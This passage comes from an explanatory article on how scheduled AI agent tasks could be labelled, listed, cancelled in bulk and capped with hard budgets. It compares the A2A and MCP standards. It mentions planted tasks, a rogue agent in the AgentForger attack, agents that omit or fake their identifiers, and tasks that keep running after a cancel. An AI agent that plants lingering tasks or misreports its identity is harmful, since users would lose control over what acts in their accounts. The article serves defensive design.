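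Government standards work is at an early stage. In February 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative and published a concept paper on how organizations could identify agents, authorize them and log their actions. A label for scheduled tasks would need the same elements, but the paper is aimed at organizations, and households don't have IT departments to put those elements together.

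The main objection is that a label can get lost between systems. If Nadia's agent creates the price check through her signed-in browser, the request looks to OpenAI as if it came from Nadia herself. Ordinary email has no standard place for an agent's identifier, so a message that triggers a Gemini schedule wouldn't show which agent sent it. A dishonest agent could also omit its identifier or supply a false one.

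A label that names the wrong creator could do more harm than no label, because Nadia might keep a planted task that appeared under her own name. If the provider knows only that a request came from her browser, the label should read "created in a browser signed in to your account", not "created by you".

### A list that other software can read

The current lists of scheduled tasks are web pages for people to read, and OpenAI leaves tasks out of personal data exports. If each provider also offered its list in a machine-readable format, one program could combine the six pages Lena had to check by hand and point out any tasks added since last month.

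Two standards for connecting agents deal with tasks, but they now differ on whether software can list them. One of them, Agent2Agent (A2A), lets one agent give work to another. This year's version added an operation called ListTasks (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). It returns only the tasks the caller is allowed to see, up to 100 per page, with the most recently updated first. Before that, a program that lost its task IDs could no longer track the work.

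By contrast, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) moved tasks into an optional extension on 28 July 2026 and removed the operation for listing them, according to the MCP changelog. The MCP proposal behind the change explains that some servers can't tell which caller a task belongs to. On such a server, a hard-to-guess task ID is the only protection, and a list could reveal one person's tasks to another. Sessions would have been another way to separate callers, but the maintainers were also removing those from the protocol.

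| | A2A 1.0 | MCP Tasks extension |
|---|---|---|
| List tasks | Yes, those the caller may see | No, removed in July 2026 |
| Look up one task by its ID | Yes | Yes |
| Cancel one task | Yes | Yes, but the server need not stop the work |
| Standard field for the creator | No | No |

In both standards, "task" means a single piece of work, such as preparing a report. It has a status such as working or completed, but no standard field for a recurring schedule. Nadia's hourly price check might therefore appear as a task only while it was running. A provider that wanted to share its schedules would need to add its own list or extend the standard.

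The help pages on scheduling from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't describe a way for an outside agent to list a user's schedules through A2A or MCP. Claude Code comes closest, since Claude has tools to create, list and delete session tasks, each of which has an eight-character ID. For local desktop tasks, an MCP tool lets a task change its own schedule or prompt, but the user has to start the run by hand and approve each change. In April, Anthropic documented the `/schedule list` command, which shows cloud tasks. All of these are for someone already working in Claude Code, not for another company's assistant.

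MCP's reason for removing the list hardly applies to ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. Their users sign in, so the provider knows which account each task belongs to. A stronger objection is that a complete list of tasks could reveal sensitive information, such as an illness, a job search or a dispute with a landlord. It could also help an attacker, who might learn that an email with a certain subject makes the user's assistant read a folder and draft a reply.

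The provider could reduce this risk by leaving the stored prompts and trigger details out of the standard export. To find and stop a task, a program needs little more than the task's ID, status, next run, creator label and connected apps. The user could sign in again to see the rest. The provider could also separate permission to read the list from permission to change it, so a program that checks for forgotten tasks couldn't edit them.

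The details of access control are easy to get wrong. Mindgard's *The MUST that Never Made it into MCP's New Tasks Extension* points out that the accepted proposal required servers to check whether each caller may access a task, and that the published extension omits this requirement. Mindgard is a security company with a commercial interest in such findings, but the accepted proposal does contain the rule. A server could apparently comply fully with the published extension and still give a task's results to anyone who had its ID.

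An export also wouldn't reveal an account Lena had forgotten. Ghumare notes that A2A has no standard registry of agents, so a program that combines lists has to be given the places to look.

### One command for everything an agent created

With labels and readable lists, a user could cancel all of an agent's tasks at once. On the evening Nadia stopped her laptop agent, a single command could have done the following:

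1. Ask OpenAI and Google for every task with that agent's label.
2. Pause those tasks, so that no new runs start.
3. Request cancellation of any run in progress.
4. Check each task again later and report any that it couldn't confirm had stopped.
5. Show Nadia the list and let her delete each task or keep it.

A2A supports part of this. Related tasks can share a context ID, so the agent could have used one ID for everything to do with the move. Ghumare gives an example of a request to list all the tasks still running in one context. A program could then cancel them one by one, but it would have to repeat this with every service the agent had used. Google offers A2A's cancel operation to business customers, as Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* documents, but its help pages on the consumer Gemini agent don't mention it.

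The fourth step is necessary because a cancellation may not work. Under MCP's published extension, a server only has to acknowledge the request and may still finish the job. Vaswani (2026), in *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension*, notes that cancelling used to return the task's current state but now returns only the acknowledgement. The program that cancelled the task may also delete its record of the task immediately. Without a list of tasks to check, it could not then find out whether the work had stopped. The program should keep the task's ID until it has confirmed the result.

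Existing controls tend to stop either one task or everything. In Claude Code, a single setting turns off the scheduler for session tasks, including any the user still wants. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 agents by Staufer and colleagues, found several with no documented way to stop them once they were running on their own. It also found that some business platforms could only stop all their agents or withdraw the whole deployment. These findings cover stopping agents, so a good result in the index wouldn't show that an agent's stored tasks stop too.

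Blocking a task's access to tools could be a backup way to stop it. AGNTCY's software checks permissions at every tool call, so an administrator's ban on Gmail searches can take effect on the next call. But its rules apply to the service making the call, which in Nadia's case is Gemini, not the laptop agent that created the monitor. A rule against the laptop agent wouldn't stop the monitor, and a rule against Gemini would also block the schedules she wanted to keep. To block only the monitor, the software would need the creator's label when Gemini makes the call. A2A doesn't solve this either, because it leaves each implementer to decide how long a permission lasts and how to revoke it.

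A thief who got into someone's account could misuse such a powerful command to turn off a daily bank-balance alert before taking the money. Pausing tasks first and notifying the user through a separate channel would make both theft and honest mistakes easier to reverse.

### Hard budgets on unattended runs

A hard budget is a limit that the scheduling software enforces regardless of the model's output. Xu and colleagues argue that defences against planted tasks should sit outside the model, as a hard budget does. By default, Springdrift allows 20 autonomous cycles and 500,000 tokens an hour. Once the agent reaches either limit, the scheduler skips further jobs until the hour's window has passed. The operator can change both limits.

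These limits would stop a runaway loop. If each exchange between Oscar's and Ines's assistants used one cycle on each side, the assistants could complete 20 exchanges an hour instead of 30. A much faster loop would reach the same limit within minutes.

But an hourly limit does little to stop tasks that run slowly for a long time. Springdrift's defaults allow 480 cycles and 12 million tokens a day. Nadia's price check and the two OpenClaw agents' nine-day exchange would have stayed far below those limits. Even the rogue agent in Zenity's AgentForger attack, at 12 runs an hour, would have stayed within the limit of 20 cycles an hour, assuming one cycle per run.

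Expiry limits how long a scheduled task can keep running, but not how much work it does in that time. A Claude Code loop that runs every minute could run about 10,000 times before it expires after seven days.

Limiting how many times a task can run before the user must renew it would address both problems. With a limit of 50 runs, an hourly task would pause after about two days, a daily one after seven weeks and a weekly one after almost a year. Users would therefore have to review the tasks that run most often more frequently than the others. The hourly package check in the earlier example, which ran 120 times, would need two renewals. That seems reasonable for a task that reads someone's email for five days.

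The provider would also need a combined budget for all the tasks from one creator. AgentForger used twelve hourly schedules, so with only a budget for each task, the attacker would have had 600 runs before all twelve paused. A combined budget again depends on a reliable label.

A single hourly limit on runs for the whole account would be simpler, but one task could then use up the runs that another needs. A stranger could trigger a Gmail task with enough emails to reach the limit just before the blood-pressure reminder was due. Springdrift skips jobs once it reaches its limit, so under the same rule the reminder would not arrive. A consumer assistant could avoid this by exempting plain reminders from the limit, since they don't need a model and can only notify their owner.
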